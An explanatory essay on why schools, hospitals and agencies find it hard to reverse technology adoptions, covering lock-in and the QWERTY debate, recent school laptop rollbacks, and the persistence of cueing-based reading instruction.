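# Why schools, hospitals and government agencies find it hard to reverse technology adoptions, and what this means for deploying AI

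## What it means to reverse an adoption

Reversing a technology adoption means deliberately ending or reducing an institution's use of a technology. Schools have tried it with laptops and reading programs, hospitals with electronic records, and governments with voting machines and payroll software. Some of these attempts succeeded and others dragged on for years. Economists study the difficulty of reversal as lock-in, sociologists study discontinuance, and health researchers study de-implementation, which means deliberately reducing or ending a practice that is ineffective or harmful. Reversal has become a more pressing issue now that the same institutions are adopting artificial intelligence, often quickly, and may later want to stop.

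Reversing an adoption can mean replacing a technology or withdrawing from its use. A hospital that drops one company's record system and buys another's has made a replacement, and its nurses still type their notes into a computer. A hospital that goes back to paper charts has made a withdrawal, because it has stopped keeping electronic records. Withdrawal can be much harder because it disrupts surrounding habits that replacement mostly leaves in place. It also requires a fallback, meaning an older system, skill or group of staff that the institution can return to.

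### From trial to routine

A decision to adopt a technology does not, on its own, commit anyone for long. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), the sociologist Everett Rogers described five stages in adopting a new idea: knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. Implementation ends in what he called routinization, when the new idea loses its separate identity and becomes part of ordinary operations. He added that in an organization, the people who implement an idea are often not the people who decided to adopt it.

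Users also change a technology as they use it. Rogers cites a national survey of American public schools in which schools were more likely to keep an innovation if they had modified it. That makes sense, since a modified program fits the school better. Adapting a tool to make it useful therefore also makes it harder to give up.

A hypothetical school district tries out a grading program in two schools. During the trial, teachers keep their paper gradebooks, so they can stop using the program at the end of any week if it turns out badly. Then the district extends the program, and new teachers learn it without ever learning the paper system. The district cuts an hour of marking time from the timetable because the software is faster. It lists experience with the program in its next job description for an office clerk, and the clerk who used to run the paper files retires. It signs a five-year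 contract with a fee for leaving early. Finally, the state writes a reporting rule on the assumption that districts have files in the program's format.

Nobody in that sequence decided that the district would never go back, but by the end a teacher who sticks with paper is breaking a rule and making work for colleagues. The district now has a usage norm, which is a shared expectation that people will use the technology, maintained through daily work, training, rules or law.

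In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), the economic historian Paul David gave a reason why such norms last. People can coordinate without anyone directing them as long as their expectations agree, and shared experience brings those expectations into agreement. He also compared an organization's information channels and codes to durable capital equipment. A reporting format or a handover routine takes a lot of work to build, serves for years, and is awkward to replace while everyone relies on it.

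### Two reasons for stopping

Rogers used "discontinuance" to mean a decision to reject an innovation after adopting it. In a statewide sample of Wisconsin farmers, about as many people dropped a given innovation in any one year as adopted it for the first time.

Everett Rogers distinguished two kinds of discontinuance, or giving up an innovation after adopting it. In a replacement discontinuance, the user switches to something better, as when pocket calculators replaced slide rules. In a disenchantment discontinuance, the user gives up the innovation because they are dissatisfied with how it performs. It may never have suited them, they may have misused it, or a government agency may have declared it unsafe. A later field survey, *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services*, applied the same distinction to people who quit online services.

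Even when a new technology seems to simply replace an old one, the old one can stay in use. Rogers describes a study that followed the spread of a new antibiotic among one hundred Illinois doctors over about seventeen months. By the end, 70 percent were prescribing it, but only 22 percent were using it exclusively.

Rogers's two kinds do not quite match replacement and withdrawal, because his distinction concerns the user's motive, whereas replacement and withdrawal describe what remains afterwards. A user who finds something better will replace the old technology, but a disenchanted user may either replace it or withdraw. In 1975, for instance, air pollution authorities in Oregon's Willamette Valley banned the burning of grass-seed fields, a method growers had used to control disease. Growers took up a new machine, the field sanitizer, for the same purpose, so this was a replacement, though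 a forced one. The American farmers who gave up chemical pesticides and fertilizers altogether, about 1 percent of the total in 1980 by Rogers's figures, came much closer to withdrawal. They accepted somewhat lower yields in return for lower costs and, often, higher prices.

Most of this evidence comes from farmers and doctors who could decide on their own to stop using a technology and do so almost immediately. A school district or health service has to persuade or overrule many people, then undo the arrangements they have built around the tool. Rates of quitting among individuals are therefore a poor guide to rates among institutions.

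### When reversal pays

Setting aside for a moment who decides, there is a simple condition for when an institution should stop. Reversal pays when its yearly benefit, multiplied by the number of years the benefit will last, exceeds the switching cost:

yearly benefit × years > switching cost

The switching cost is the one-time burden of leaving a technology, in money, time, retraining and disruption. The benefit of stopping has to be net, so anything useful the technology does is subtracted from it.

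As an invented example, suppose a school district would save $200 per teacher per year for five years by dropping a classroom program, and would spend $500 to retrain each teacher. In a trial with 20 teachers, it would save $20,000 and spend $10,000, so it should drop the program. With 1,000 teachers, it would save $1 million and spend $500,000, so it should still drop it. Wider use multiplies the savings and the retraining cost by the same number, so it doesn't change the decision.

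The answer depends on what the district dismantled along the way. If it has sold its textbooks and closed its print shop, and restoring them costs $400,000, the cost of stopping rises to $900,000, only $100,000 less than the gain. Money that arrives over five years is also worth less than the same sum today. The web page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states the stricter test: the discounted present value of the gain must exceed the switching cost. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the district's $1 million gain shrinks to about $866,000, and stopping no longer pays.

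This is the usual way in which switching costs rise with use. Headcount matters less than the disappearance of the fallback, the growth of other systems that depend on the tool, and the arrival of staff who have never worked without it. The district in the example has reached lock-in, a state in which switching costs hold an institution to a technology that it would not choose afresh. (An institution that expects to learn more about a tool may also find it worth paying to keep the old way alive, simply to have the choice later.)

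Sunk costs are what the institution has already spent and cannot get back, and they should play no part in the decision. If the district paid $3 million for the program, that money is gone whether it keeps the program or drops it. Even so, Rogers noticed that spending a lot of money on a choice tends to make people stick with it, and that people often seek out only the information that supports a choice they have already made. Psychologists have since tested both tendencies in experiments.

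Sunk costs and switching costs are easy to confuse because one event can produce both. Last year's training on the current program is a sunk cost, while next year's training on whatever replaces it is a switching cost. A cancellation fee is also a switching cost, even if the institution signed the contract long ago, because it pays the fee only if it leaves. Laptops the institution already owns should be valued by the work they can still do, regardless of their purchase price.

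### QWERTY and the early users

Switching costs explain why an institution keeps a technology, but not how so many institutions came to use the same one, possibly the wrong one. Economists approach that question through path dependence, in which early choices shape which later choices are affordable. The standard example, the typewriter keyboard, comes from David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

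Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged his typewriter's keys partly to stop the typebars from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival machines without typebars did not need the layout. Some of them offered an "Ideal" keyboard with DHIATENSOR in the home row, ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began offering QWERTY.

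David based his explanation on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and whose developers fitted it to Remington's keyboard layout. He identified three features of what followed.

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its keyboard.
- Economies of scale: each office that bought QWERTY gave typists a reason to learn it, and each typist who learned it gave offices a reason to buy it.
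- Quasi-irreversible investment: typists could not cheaply unlearn what their fingers knew.

Manufacturers could change a keyboard at little expense, so they adapted the machines to the people who used them. The industry had gone, in David's words, "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". In schools and hospitals, too, equipment is the visible expense, but retraining staff may be harder than replacing the equipment.

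The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the process mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper whose argument he published in a journal in 1989. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience with it accumulates and it improves. Economists call this increasing returns.

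In a simple example, a buyer's favorite technology has a basic value of 5, the other has a basic value of 4, and each earlier adopter adds 0.25 to the value of the technology it chose. The buyer will choose the other technology if it leads by more than four adopters.

| | Value of A to a buyer who prefers B | Value of B to the same buyer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier adopters | 4 | 5 | B |
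| 7 have A, 2 have B | 5.75 | 5.50 | A |
| 27 have A, 2 have B | 10.75 | 5.50 | A |

Once seven buyers have A and two have B, every later buyer chooses A regardless of taste. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, describes this threshold as an absorbing barrier, a point of no return. With these numbers, the market reaches such a barrier after 25 purchases on average. A and B are equally likely to win, and the order in which a few early buyers happen to arrive determines which one does.

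The last row matters for policy because the discount needed to win back a buyer who prefers B grows with adoption. Just after the market tips, a little over 0.25 would be enough, but twenty adopters later it would take more than 5.25. Arthur also showed that the winner can be the worse technology in the long run, if the loser would have improved faster with use. These results don't hold under diminishing returns, as with hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first and later ones cost more. In that case the market settles into a predictable split.

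Buyers in Arthur's model choose once and keep what they chose, so the model describes how they converge on a technology but leaves out the cost to any one of them of switching. Accounting for that requires David's point about skills and a calculation of what switching costs.

### The case for staying put

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think most of this is a fable. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. Those experiments supposedly showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found the Navy report and criticized its methods in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine *Reason*. The Navy had measured the Dvorak and QWERTY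 groups differently, which cut the QWERTY typists' recorded improvement by almost half. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and according to a later researcher, Earle Strong, he ran the experiment.

Strong's study for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s is close to a direct test of the reversal condition. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. He then continued their training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill got extra practice on QWERTY. The Dvorak group improved more slowly, and Strong concluded that the switch would never recover its cost.

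Strong's study was small, with ten typists in each group, but two other studies, in 1973 and 1978, also found that typists needed about 100 hours to get roughly back to where they had started. This fits Strong's result and not the Navy's. Strong also rightly compared switching with improving the typists' existing skills, rather than with leaving them as they were, a choice that debates about reversal often get wrong.

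Liebowitz and Margolis make a further argument that is weaker. Computer keyboards can change layout at almost no cost, they point out, and few people bother. But the hardware was never the expensive part in David's account. Retraining was, and a software switch doesn't reduce it. (The QWERTY legend has outlived all of this, incidentally. Rogers (2003), in the fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, still told readers that the layout was intentionally inefficient.)

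*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), by Liebowitz and Margolis, offers a more general way to sort cases into three kinds. In the first, early choices shape later ones and no harm results. In the second, people choose sensibly on what they know, then learn better and regret an outcome that is now too costly to change. In the third, the only kind with a real error to fix, people failed to take a better option that was known and attainable, all costs included. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that markets rarely produce such errors, because somebody can profit by fixing them. A seller with a better product can offer training or discounts, or make it work with the old equipment. Users of the DOS operating system moved to Windows, which let them keep their hardware, when moving to a Macintosh would have meant throwing much of it out.

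Other evidence is mixed. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) recounts how Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none. Doug Puffert's history of railway gauges gives each side some support. According to a review quoted by the economist Peter Klein in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (2010), it dispels the idea that market participants had perfect foresight, but also suggests that they understood the feedback behind lock-in and tried to use it to lock in the gauge they favored. A software vendor who understands this feedback equally well has an obvious reason to charge little for the first sale.

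The objection is weaker for schools, hospitals and government agencies. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but conceded that less is known about nonmarket settings. Their argument depends on someone being able to profit from breaking the lock-in, and fewer people are in that position around a public agency. The official who would have to pay for a reversal this year may be gone when the benefits arrive, and the nurses or teachers who work with a bad system every day usually don't control the budget. A technology's survival in a public institution is therefore weaker evidence that it is worth keeping than its survival in a competitive market would be.

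An institution's decision to keep or leave a system is some evidence of which choice was better, but it is not conclusive. An institution that keeps a system its staff dislike may have judged correctly that switching was not worthwhile, and one that leaves may have lost more than it gained. To call a case harmful lock-in, one has to show that a better alternative was within reach and that the gain from moving to it would have exceeded the full cost of the move, including the cost of rebuilding any fallback the institution had given up.

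## One-to-one laptop programs in schools

A one-to-one program gives every pupil a laptop or tablet, usually to carry between school and home. The older arrangement was a computer lab or a cart of laptops that several classes shared. American districts have been starting and abandoning one-to-one programs for more than twenty years, and abandoning them has become harder. Schools that dropped their programs in the 2000s still used textbooks and chalkboards every day. During the pandemic, many of the schools that now want to stop moved their lessons, homework and tests online, and most of them are giving up only part of the program.

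### Early programs and early withdrawals

Maine was the first state to start a program, in 2002, and others, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and South Dakota, then helped buy laptops for thousands of students. In 2006 two consulting firms surveyed the country's 2,500 largest school districts. A quarter of the 1,000 that replied already had one-to-one computing, and half expected to have it by 2011. Yet *Seeing No Progress, Some Schools Drop Laptops* (Hu, 2007) reported that some early adopters were already dropping their programs.

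One was Liverpool, a district of nearly 8,000 students near Syracuse, New York. Its administrators had wanted every student in grades 10 to 12 to lease a laptop, but made the program voluntary after parents protested. Families paid $25 a month and the state paid about $300,000 a year. By 2007 three-quarters of the students had laptops, and 80 to 100 machines broke every month. Students used the laptops to swap test answers and got around the school's security. The school board president said that after seven years there was "literally no evidence" of an effect on achievement, and the district decided to phase out the laptops.

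Liverpool could end its program fairly easily because it had never fully depended on the laptops. A quarter of the students had not leased one, so teachers of mixed classes could not assume that everyone had a laptop. Some teachers had stopped using laptops because technical glitches kept them from finishing lessons, and most math teachers preferred graphing calculators, which students could use on the state's exams. The district gave up only individual laptops. It still had 280 shared ones, and it planned to buy more and to open the building in the evenings for students who needed a computer.

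Broward County, Florida, stopped sooner. It leased 6,000 laptops for four schools at a cost of $7.2 million, and paid more than $100,000 a year for repairs that the warranties didn't cover. After reviewing the pilot's costs, it shelved a $275 million plan to equip all of its more than 260,000 students. Broward spent less than 3 percent of the full price to learn that it could not afford the program, and it stopped before any school outside the pilot had come to rely on the laptops.

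Los Angeles also dropped its plan to give every student a device. After the district had spent nearly two years on a troubled effort to give iPads to 641,000 students, its interim superintendent announced in February 2015 that it could not afford a device for everyone (Herold, 2015, *L.A. Shifts Gears Over Computers-for-All-Students Policy*). When the pandemic came, the district again set out to equip every student.

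### How schools came to depend on the devices

By then laptops had become much cheaper. Broward's leases had cost $1,200 a machine, but in 2016 McPherson Middle School in Kansas bought every student a Chromebook, a basic laptop that runs Google's software, for $225 each. When schools closed in 2020, tens of billions of dollars in federal relief removed most of the remaining cost barrier. Districts tripled or quadrupled their stock of devices within one school year, according to the education reporter Alyson Klein (2022). By the start of the 2021–22 year, 96 percent of public schools reported that they had given devices to students who needed them.

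That figure comes from *America's tech-filled classrooms are facing a backlash against school-assigned devices* (Gecker, 2026), which also reports that many schools then moved money from textbooks, workbooks and printing to digital versions. An eighth grader in Los Angeles now does nearly all her homework online, takes her history tests on a computer and solves algebra problems with a finger on a touch screen. A sixth-grade teacher there prefers pen and paper but has to use laptops and apps for certain activities. The teachers' union puts the district's educational technology contracts at $1.6 billion.

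Rules and routines outside the classroom also came to depend on students having laptops. Pennsylvania recently required students to take their state exams online. In Fresno, California, parents logged in to reading workshops on their children's school laptops. These are examples of path dependence, because each choice made sense once every child had a laptop and made the laptops harder to take away.

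The norm of using school devices is strong in Lower Merion, a wealthy suburb of Philadelphia. Parents there petitioned for the right to opt their children out of devices during school, and the district answered that this was not possible. Wild, Faheid and Kirkos reported in *Covid launched a new era of technology-led learning* that parents were still pressing for the right in October 2026. Someone would have to make paper versions of lessons, quizzes and homework for any child without a laptop.

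More than 30 states have limited or banned cellphones in school, and few lessons depended on them. Bryce Fiedler, who runs an education leadership network in North Carolina, told Carolina Public Press that separating schools from laptops would be "a bigger lift" than a phone ban.

Keeping the laptops costs money as well. Schools tend to replace them every three to five years. Laptops bought during the pandemic are now reaching that age, and the relief money is gone. In a North Carolina survey, more than half of the public and charter schools that responded had no funding source for replacements. Districts have a good opportunity to reconsider when their laptops are wearing out, before they pay for new ones.

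### Fresno's payback period

Fresno Unified made that decision because of repair costs. The district had given every student a laptop for almost six years. Up to 30 percent of the devices were damaged or went missing in a school year, at a cost of about $4 million annually, according to Local News Matters. Parents were supposed to pay $40 for a damaged laptop and $100 for a lost one, and the district replaced broken machines at its technology centers, which many parents never used. In November 2025 the district began collecting the laptops of its 40,000 elementary pupils and switching to classroom sets, at a one-time cost of $8 million. Pupils still use computers at school, so Fresno has reversed only the practice of sending them home.

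The payback period is the time it takes for savings to equal the money spent up front. If classroom sets saved the full $4 million a year from the first day, Fresno would recover its $8 million in two years. The table shows the payback periods for smaller savings. It assumes that savings begin as soon as the money is spent and stay the same each year. The last column discounts them at 5 percent a year.

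| Share of the $4 million saved | Yearly saving | Payback | Payback, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | $3.8 million | 2.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 70 percent | $2.8 million | 2.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 50 percent | $2.0 million | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |

The early results are close to the top row. District Management Group's *Applying an Academic Return on Investment Approach to IT* covers schools that had used classroom sets for almost the full school year by June 2026. Their repairs fell from about 4,100 to about 300, lost devices from about 425 to 3, and estimated maintenance costs by 95 percent. These figures call for some caution because the consultancy is describing the success of its own method. The schools also account for only about a third of the 13,000 repairs that elementary schools used to generate each year. But a large drop is to be expected, since a laptop that stays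 in the classroom can't get broken on the way home.

The district projects a payback of under three years, perhaps sooner once it counts the replacement laptops it would otherwise have bought. That margin matters because a set that lasted four years and saved half of the old bill would only just repay its cost, and would fall short after discounting.

Those sums cover the district's budget but not what families lost. The old repair bill came to about $100 per child per year across 40,000 pupils, which was roughly the cost of letting the laptops go home. Some families benefited a lot from that spending. At Greenberg Elementary, where nearly 96 percent of students are socioeconomically disadvantaged, the teacher Jacquilla Burris runs an after-school program where struggling readers used to read books on their laptops. The program doesn't have enough devices of its own, and she said the children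 had become less engaged since returning theirs. Parents who had used their children's laptops to join the program's reading workshops took part less. She also said that a father might use the family's school laptop to fill out job applications.

Fresno set up a pool of loaner computers to soften this, and it doesn't charge families who return one damaged. It also installed the classroom laptops before collecting the old ones, so no pupil went without during the change. In the closing survey, staff rated the new arrangement 4.0 out of 5 on average, and families rated it 3.6. These averages don't show how it affected the minority without a computer at home, whom the program had helped most.

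### What the 2026 reversals keep

Other places are pulling back for different reasons, and they too are keeping much of the technology. McPherson Middle School did so because the laptops were distracting students. Its principal, Inge Esping, banned phones in 2022, but students went on playing games and bullying one another on their Chromebooks. The school blocked Spotify and YouTube and then stopped students from messaging each other through school email, but teachers still spent so much time policing the laptops that it cut into their teaching (The Star, *Chromebook remorse*, 2026). In December 2025 the school told all 480 students to return their Chromebooks. Students now take most notes by hand, and the laptops stay in classroom carts until teachers need them for particular assignments. McPherson reused laptops it already owned, while Fresno paid $8 million, or $200 per pupil, for its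 change.

Larger systems have mostly set different rules for different ages.

| | Youngest pupils | Middle grades | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon-McMillan, Pennsylvania | No regular access through grade 2 | Shared carts in grades 3–8 | One device each, to take home |
| Los Angeles | No district devices through grade 1, then time limits and shared carts encouraged | Time limits; home use if a parent opts in | Time limits; home use if a parent opts in |
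| Utah's model policy | Tight limits through grade 3, no home use through grade 6 | Home use if a parent consents | Home use unless a parent objects |

Canon-McMillan, a district of 5,400 students near Pittsburgh, found it easy to drop Chromebooks for K-2 students partly because it has for years refused to consider any curriculum that doesn't come with printed textbooks and workbooks. Its superintendent, Greg Taranto, says in *Why This District Is Getting Rid of Chromebooks for K-2 Students* (Langreo, 2026) that print costs a little more than digital, but that buying fewer Chromebooks should roughly offset the difference. He thinks districts that went fully digital face a harder financial problem, and he advises them to switch one subject at a time, buying printed materials whenever a subject comes up for renewal. The switch then takes as long as the purchasing cycle, but the district avoids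 paying twice for the same year's materials.

The Los Angeles school board voted in April 2026 to limit student screen time, as K-12 Dive reported, and approved the detailed policy in June. A draft in May allowed no more than 20 minutes a day in grades 2 and 3 and recommended 90 to 180 minutes in high school, according to EdCal's *LAUSD considers limiting student screen use by grade spans*. The board later tightened the limits for several grades. Laptop carts will cost up to $4 million, and software to track screen time and block content will cost another $1 million a year, according to LAist's *New LAUSD screen time rules*. The district will therefore pay both for the technology and for restricting its use. One board member worried that schools would end up counting minutes and auditing classrooms instead of judging what students had learned. Senior administrators then went beyond the board's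 vote and, on their own authority, stopped all student use of generative AI on district devices until further notice, as Education Week (2026) reported.

Utah's law is milder than it first appears. The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) prohibits "a required ratio" of one device to one student, whereas Mak (2026), in *The post-pandemic classroom is quietly ditching the laptop-for-every-kid model*, writes that it prohibits one device per student from kindergarten to third grade. The law also directs the state board to write a model policy that bars "all screen-time" in those grades, apart from computer science and state tests. It defines screen time as use without instruction, guidance or interaction from a teacher, so a second grader who works on a tablet with a teacher's guidance would fall outside the ban. Districts have until July 2027 to adopt the model policy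 or an amended version with a similar structure, and the model applies by default to any that adopt neither. The legislature provided no money for the change.

Sweden did provide money for its return to printed textbooks. The Daily Star's *Swedish schools turn back to paper amid worries over digital impact* describes how the country rapidly expanded the use of devices in schools from around 2010, then changed course in 2023 after a review by neuroscientists and pediatric experts. By then, many Swedish schools did not have enough suitable textbooks. The Government of Sweden's *Government investing in more reading time and less screen time* (2024) lists grants for textbooks and teachers' guides of 685 million kronor in 2023, 658 million in 2024 and 755 million in 2025, then 555 million a year. The first three years total about 2.1 billion kronor, or roughly $70 million to $80 million a year.

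Swedish schools had let their supply of textbooks run down, and the country is now rebuilding this fallback and protecting it by law. Since July 2024, the Education Act has required that pupils have access to textbooks, so a future government that wanted to replace them with tablets would have to amend the act or find a way around it. The education agency is still developing digital tests for older pupils, though the year 3 national tests will stay on paper.

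By late July 2026, lawmakers in at least 17 American states had introduced or debated limits on classroom screens, and six states had enacted them. Few schools have gone as far as Thales Academy, a private school network based in North Carolina. It cut back iPads in its junior high grades, liked the results, and announced it would remove dedicated devices from high school.

### Why the youngest pupils go first

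Nearly every public system in this group has started with its youngest children, as much because of how hard the programs are to reverse as because of children's needs.

Young children usually have one teacher for most of the day, and that teacher can decide when they use laptops. Nick Melvoin, who drafted the Los Angeles resolution, said that limits are much harder to manage in secondary schools, where teachers must coordinate across five or six subjects. The board responded by dividing the limits by subject from middle school on.

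Online state tests also make it harder for schools to give up laptops. American states begin annual reading and math tests in third grade, so a district can take laptops from its kindergartners without leaving them unprepared for an online exam. Canon-McMillan drew its line there, between grades 2 and 3. The rules in Los Angeles and Utah make exceptions for state tests.

In Fresno, the elementary schools also had the most breakages, and surveys of staff and families suggested that young pupils had less need to take laptops home. A typical high school student types essays, does research and finds assignments through an online system. Replacing all of that would mean a lot of new work for teachers.

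There is also a sound educational argument for removing devices from the early grades. Sweden's government holds that children learn to read and write best with physical books, pen and paper, and Taranto wants young children to spend their time with teachers, not in front of screens. But the cost explanation fits better with which grades keep their devices. Arlington, Virginia, no longer gives out iPads before first grade, but still requires students in grades 6 to 12 to have school devices. Much of the recent evidence on classroom distraction concerns 15-year-olds, whose devices districts are least likely to remove. A smooth withdrawal from kindergarten is therefore weak evidence that the same district could withdraw devices from tenth grade. McPherson is a better test, since its students are in grades 6 to 8.

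### What the devices did for learning

The best comparison of schools with and without laptops is still a Texas study that began in 2004. The Texas Center for Educational Research, a nonprofit group, followed 21 middle schools whose students received laptops that year and 21 whose students did not. By 2007 it had found no overall difference in state test scores, although some data suggested that high-achieving students with laptops might do better in math. With 21 schools in each group, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one. When six of the schools without laptops were offered them in 2007, all six declined.

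Mark Warschauer, an education professor at the University of California, Irvine, supports laptop programs, but his study of ten schools in California and Maine from 2003 to 2005 also found no evidence that laptops raised state test scores. Two of the schools had dropped their laptops by 2007.

Newer evidence comes from the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Distraction by digital devices was associated with lower science scores in 59 of 82 education systems, according to Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026). The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 28 percent of students in the organization's mostly wealthy member countries said devices distracted their classmates in most or every science lesson.

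Moderate use for learning, however, went with better results. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, said scores start to fall at about three hours a day of classroom technology, K-12 Dive reported. Students averaged 1.7 hours a day on devices for learning at school, well below that point. They spent another hour a day there on devices for leisure, which is the more obvious target for cuts.

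These PISA results are correlations. Struggling schools may rely more on software, and bored students may be more distracted and also score lower for other reasons. The survey also measured hours of use, not whether each child had a device, so it can't show whether shared laptop carts are better than one-to-one programs.

If giving students laptops had no effect on test scores in Texas, taking the laptops away probably would not raise scores much either. Anyone who expects a gain has to argue that conditions have changed since 2004, when laptops were an addition to textbooks. That is plausible, because in many schools laptops have since replaced textbooks and brought far more entertainment into the classroom, but it still needs to be tested.

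Few of the districts now pulling back on laptops are set up to test the effects. Canon-McMillan plans no formal measurement. Fresno did better than most by defining its measures before it began, but the published results cover repairs, costs and satisfaction, not reading scores. In Burke County, North Carolina, the school board urged teachers in 2025 to put pen and paper first. Parents and educators have since reported better reading comprehension, and test scores rose overall, but the district noted that other things had changed too. Where some schools in a district pull back months before others, as in Fresno, comparing their test scores would cost fairly little.

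### The case for keeping them

Defenders of the devices mostly cite access, fairness and skills, which test scores may not measure well. When the board adopted its policy, Los Angeles officials warned that the policy could set back efforts to close the digital divide, the gap between families with and without computers and internet access. One grandmother told the board that her whole family shares one computer. The district's research office replied, in effect, that access alone doesn't improve results. It added that unrestricted take-home devices create their own fairness problems, because some families can supervise their children more than others.

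The need for access is a strong reason to provide laptops to families who lack a computer, but a weak reason to send one home with every child. Loans can serve those families at much lower cost, as long as they are easy to get. Los Angeles lets pupils of any age check out a device, and Fresno has a similar loaner pool. Some of the families who most need a laptop may not ask for one, so districts should count who borrows.

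Warschauer argued that laptops help with "innovation, creativity, autonomy and independent research" and that schools like Liverpool might be giving up before their teachers had learned to use them well. In Yarmouth, Maine, for example, middle schoolers had used their laptops to make a Spanish book for poor children in Guatemala. His point about time has some merit, because a program can look worse in its early years than it would later. But Liverpool had run its program for seven years, and Warschauer didn't say how long a school should wait before judging the results. Without a time limit, the same argument could justify keeping any program.

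Savage (2026) reports in *Back to books* that critics of Sweden's turn to paper, including technology companies, educators and computer scientists, argue that it could hurt pupils' job prospects and even the economy. Technology companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but they could still be right. Canon-McMillan responds to this concern by teaching technology as a subject, without giving each pupil a laptop. Pupils take a technology class every year from fifth to eighth grade, which covers robotics, programming and computer-aided design.

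A more modest objection is that minutes are the wrong thing to limit. In OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026), one critic said that "not all minutes are equal," since passively watching videos differs from the interactive work many teachers assign. Mak, who researches computer science education, likewise found that technology helped most when students used it to investigate questions, build models and explain their reasoning. A rule based on quality would fit the evidence better, but it is harder to enforce than a limit on minutes or a rule about where laptops are stored overnight. Keeping them on a cart at least means that a teacher has to decide to bring them out.

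## Reading curricula built on cueing

American schools have also spent years trying to stop using cueing to teach reading. Unlike the laptop programs, cueing involves almost no hardware, so a school that drops it has little to repair or collect. But teachers learned the method in college, made it a habit, and built classroom libraries around it, which has kept it in many classrooms more than twenty years after a national panel endorsed a different approach.

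### Two ways to read an unknown word

Three-cueing teaches children to work out an unfamiliar word from the meaning of the passage, the structure of the sentence and the look of the letters. According to Loveland Magazine, an Ohio publication, they learn to ask whether a guess makes sense, sounds right and looks right. Teachers may also ask what the picture suggests or what the first letter is.

Suppose a first grader is reading "The cat sat on the rug" beside a picture of the scene, and she doesn't know the last word. A teacher who uses cueing might tell her to look at the picture and think about what would make sense. She says "mat," which fits the picture and the grammar, so the teacher asks whether the word looks right. The girl notices the *r* and tries "rug," which is correct, though she has used only one letter of the word.

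Systematic phonics teaches the links between letters and sounds directly and in a planned order, and has children practice on words made from the links they know. By the time the girl meets this sentence, she has learned the sounds of *r*, short *u* and *g*. She says the three sounds and blends them into "rug," and can then use the picture to check that she has understood. Much of the teaching happens before she opens the book. In one lesson that LAist described, a teacher had pupils think about the position of their mouths and count the sounds in "map."

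Both methods get the girl through the sentence, and cueing may get her there sooner. Cueing causes trouble later, when books have no pictures and dozens of words would make sense in the gap. Cognitive scientists disproved the theory behind cueing decades ago, according to *New research shows controversial Reading Recovery program eventually had a negative impact* (Hanford and Peak, 2022). Critics say that a child taught this way can look like a good reader in first grade without the skills needed for harder books.

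### How cueing became the norm

Cueing reached most classrooms as part of balanced literacy, a loosely structured approach that leaves much to the teacher's judgment. Children choose short books before they can sound out all the words. Most also get some phonics, though often not in a planned sequence. *Which States Have Passed ‘Science of Reading’ Laws* (Schwartz, 2022) reports that most American teachers say they practice balanced literacy.

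Reading Recovery, a tutoring program from New Zealand for struggling first-grade readers, played an important part in spreading cueing. It came to Ohio in 1984. A specially trained teacher works alone with one child for 30 minutes a day over 12 to 20 weeks. According to Blueprints' *Reading Recovery*, each teacher first takes a year-long academic course run jointly by universities and school districts, and the program was operating in 48 states by the early 1990s. A district that joined therefore gained a teacher with a year's training in the method and a collection of books to go with it.

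Two other products, both sold by the publisher Heinemann, brought similar ideas to whole classes. Lucy Calkins, a professor at Teachers College, Columbia University, wrote Units of Study, a set of lesson plans for reading and writing. Irene Fountas of Lesley University and Gay Su Pinnell of Ohio State, the American home of Reading Recovery, created a system of books sorted by difficulty. A teacher listens to a child read aloud, assigns her a level and steers her toward books at that level.

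These pieces depended on one another much as typists and QWERTY machines did. Teachers used the assessment to choose each child's books, and the books suited the way teachers had learned to prompt. A teacher who wanted to switch to phonics could not just change her prompts, because a beginner who knows ten letter sounds can't sound out most of the words in an ordinary leveled book. She also needed different books, a different test and knowledge of letter patterns that her college might never have taught her. Klein reported that by 2019, 75 percent of teachers working with early readers were teaching three-cueing.

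### Why the research panel changed so little

In 2000 the National Reading Panel, a group of experts convened at the request of Congress, reviewed the research and endorsed systematic phonics. It also named phonemic awareness (hearing the separate sounds in words), fluency, vocabulary and comprehension as essential. Reading First, a federal program that started in 2002, spent about $6 billion applying these findings through training, materials and tests.

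For *The Reading First Impact Study*, the research firm Abt Associates assessed more than 30,000 pupils in grades 1 to 3 and made more than 1,300 classroom observations. Teachers spent more time on the five elements and first graders decoded words better, but comprehension scores did not improve. Education Week (2008) reported that Russ Whitehurst, who then ran the Education Department's research arm, said nobody should celebrate a $6 billion program with no effect on comprehension.

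Defenders objected that many comparison schools had received the same training and materials, which would shrink any measured difference. The objection is fair, because the study measured how much schools gained from the grant, which doesn't show how much phonics helps children. Congress still stopped funding the program the next year.

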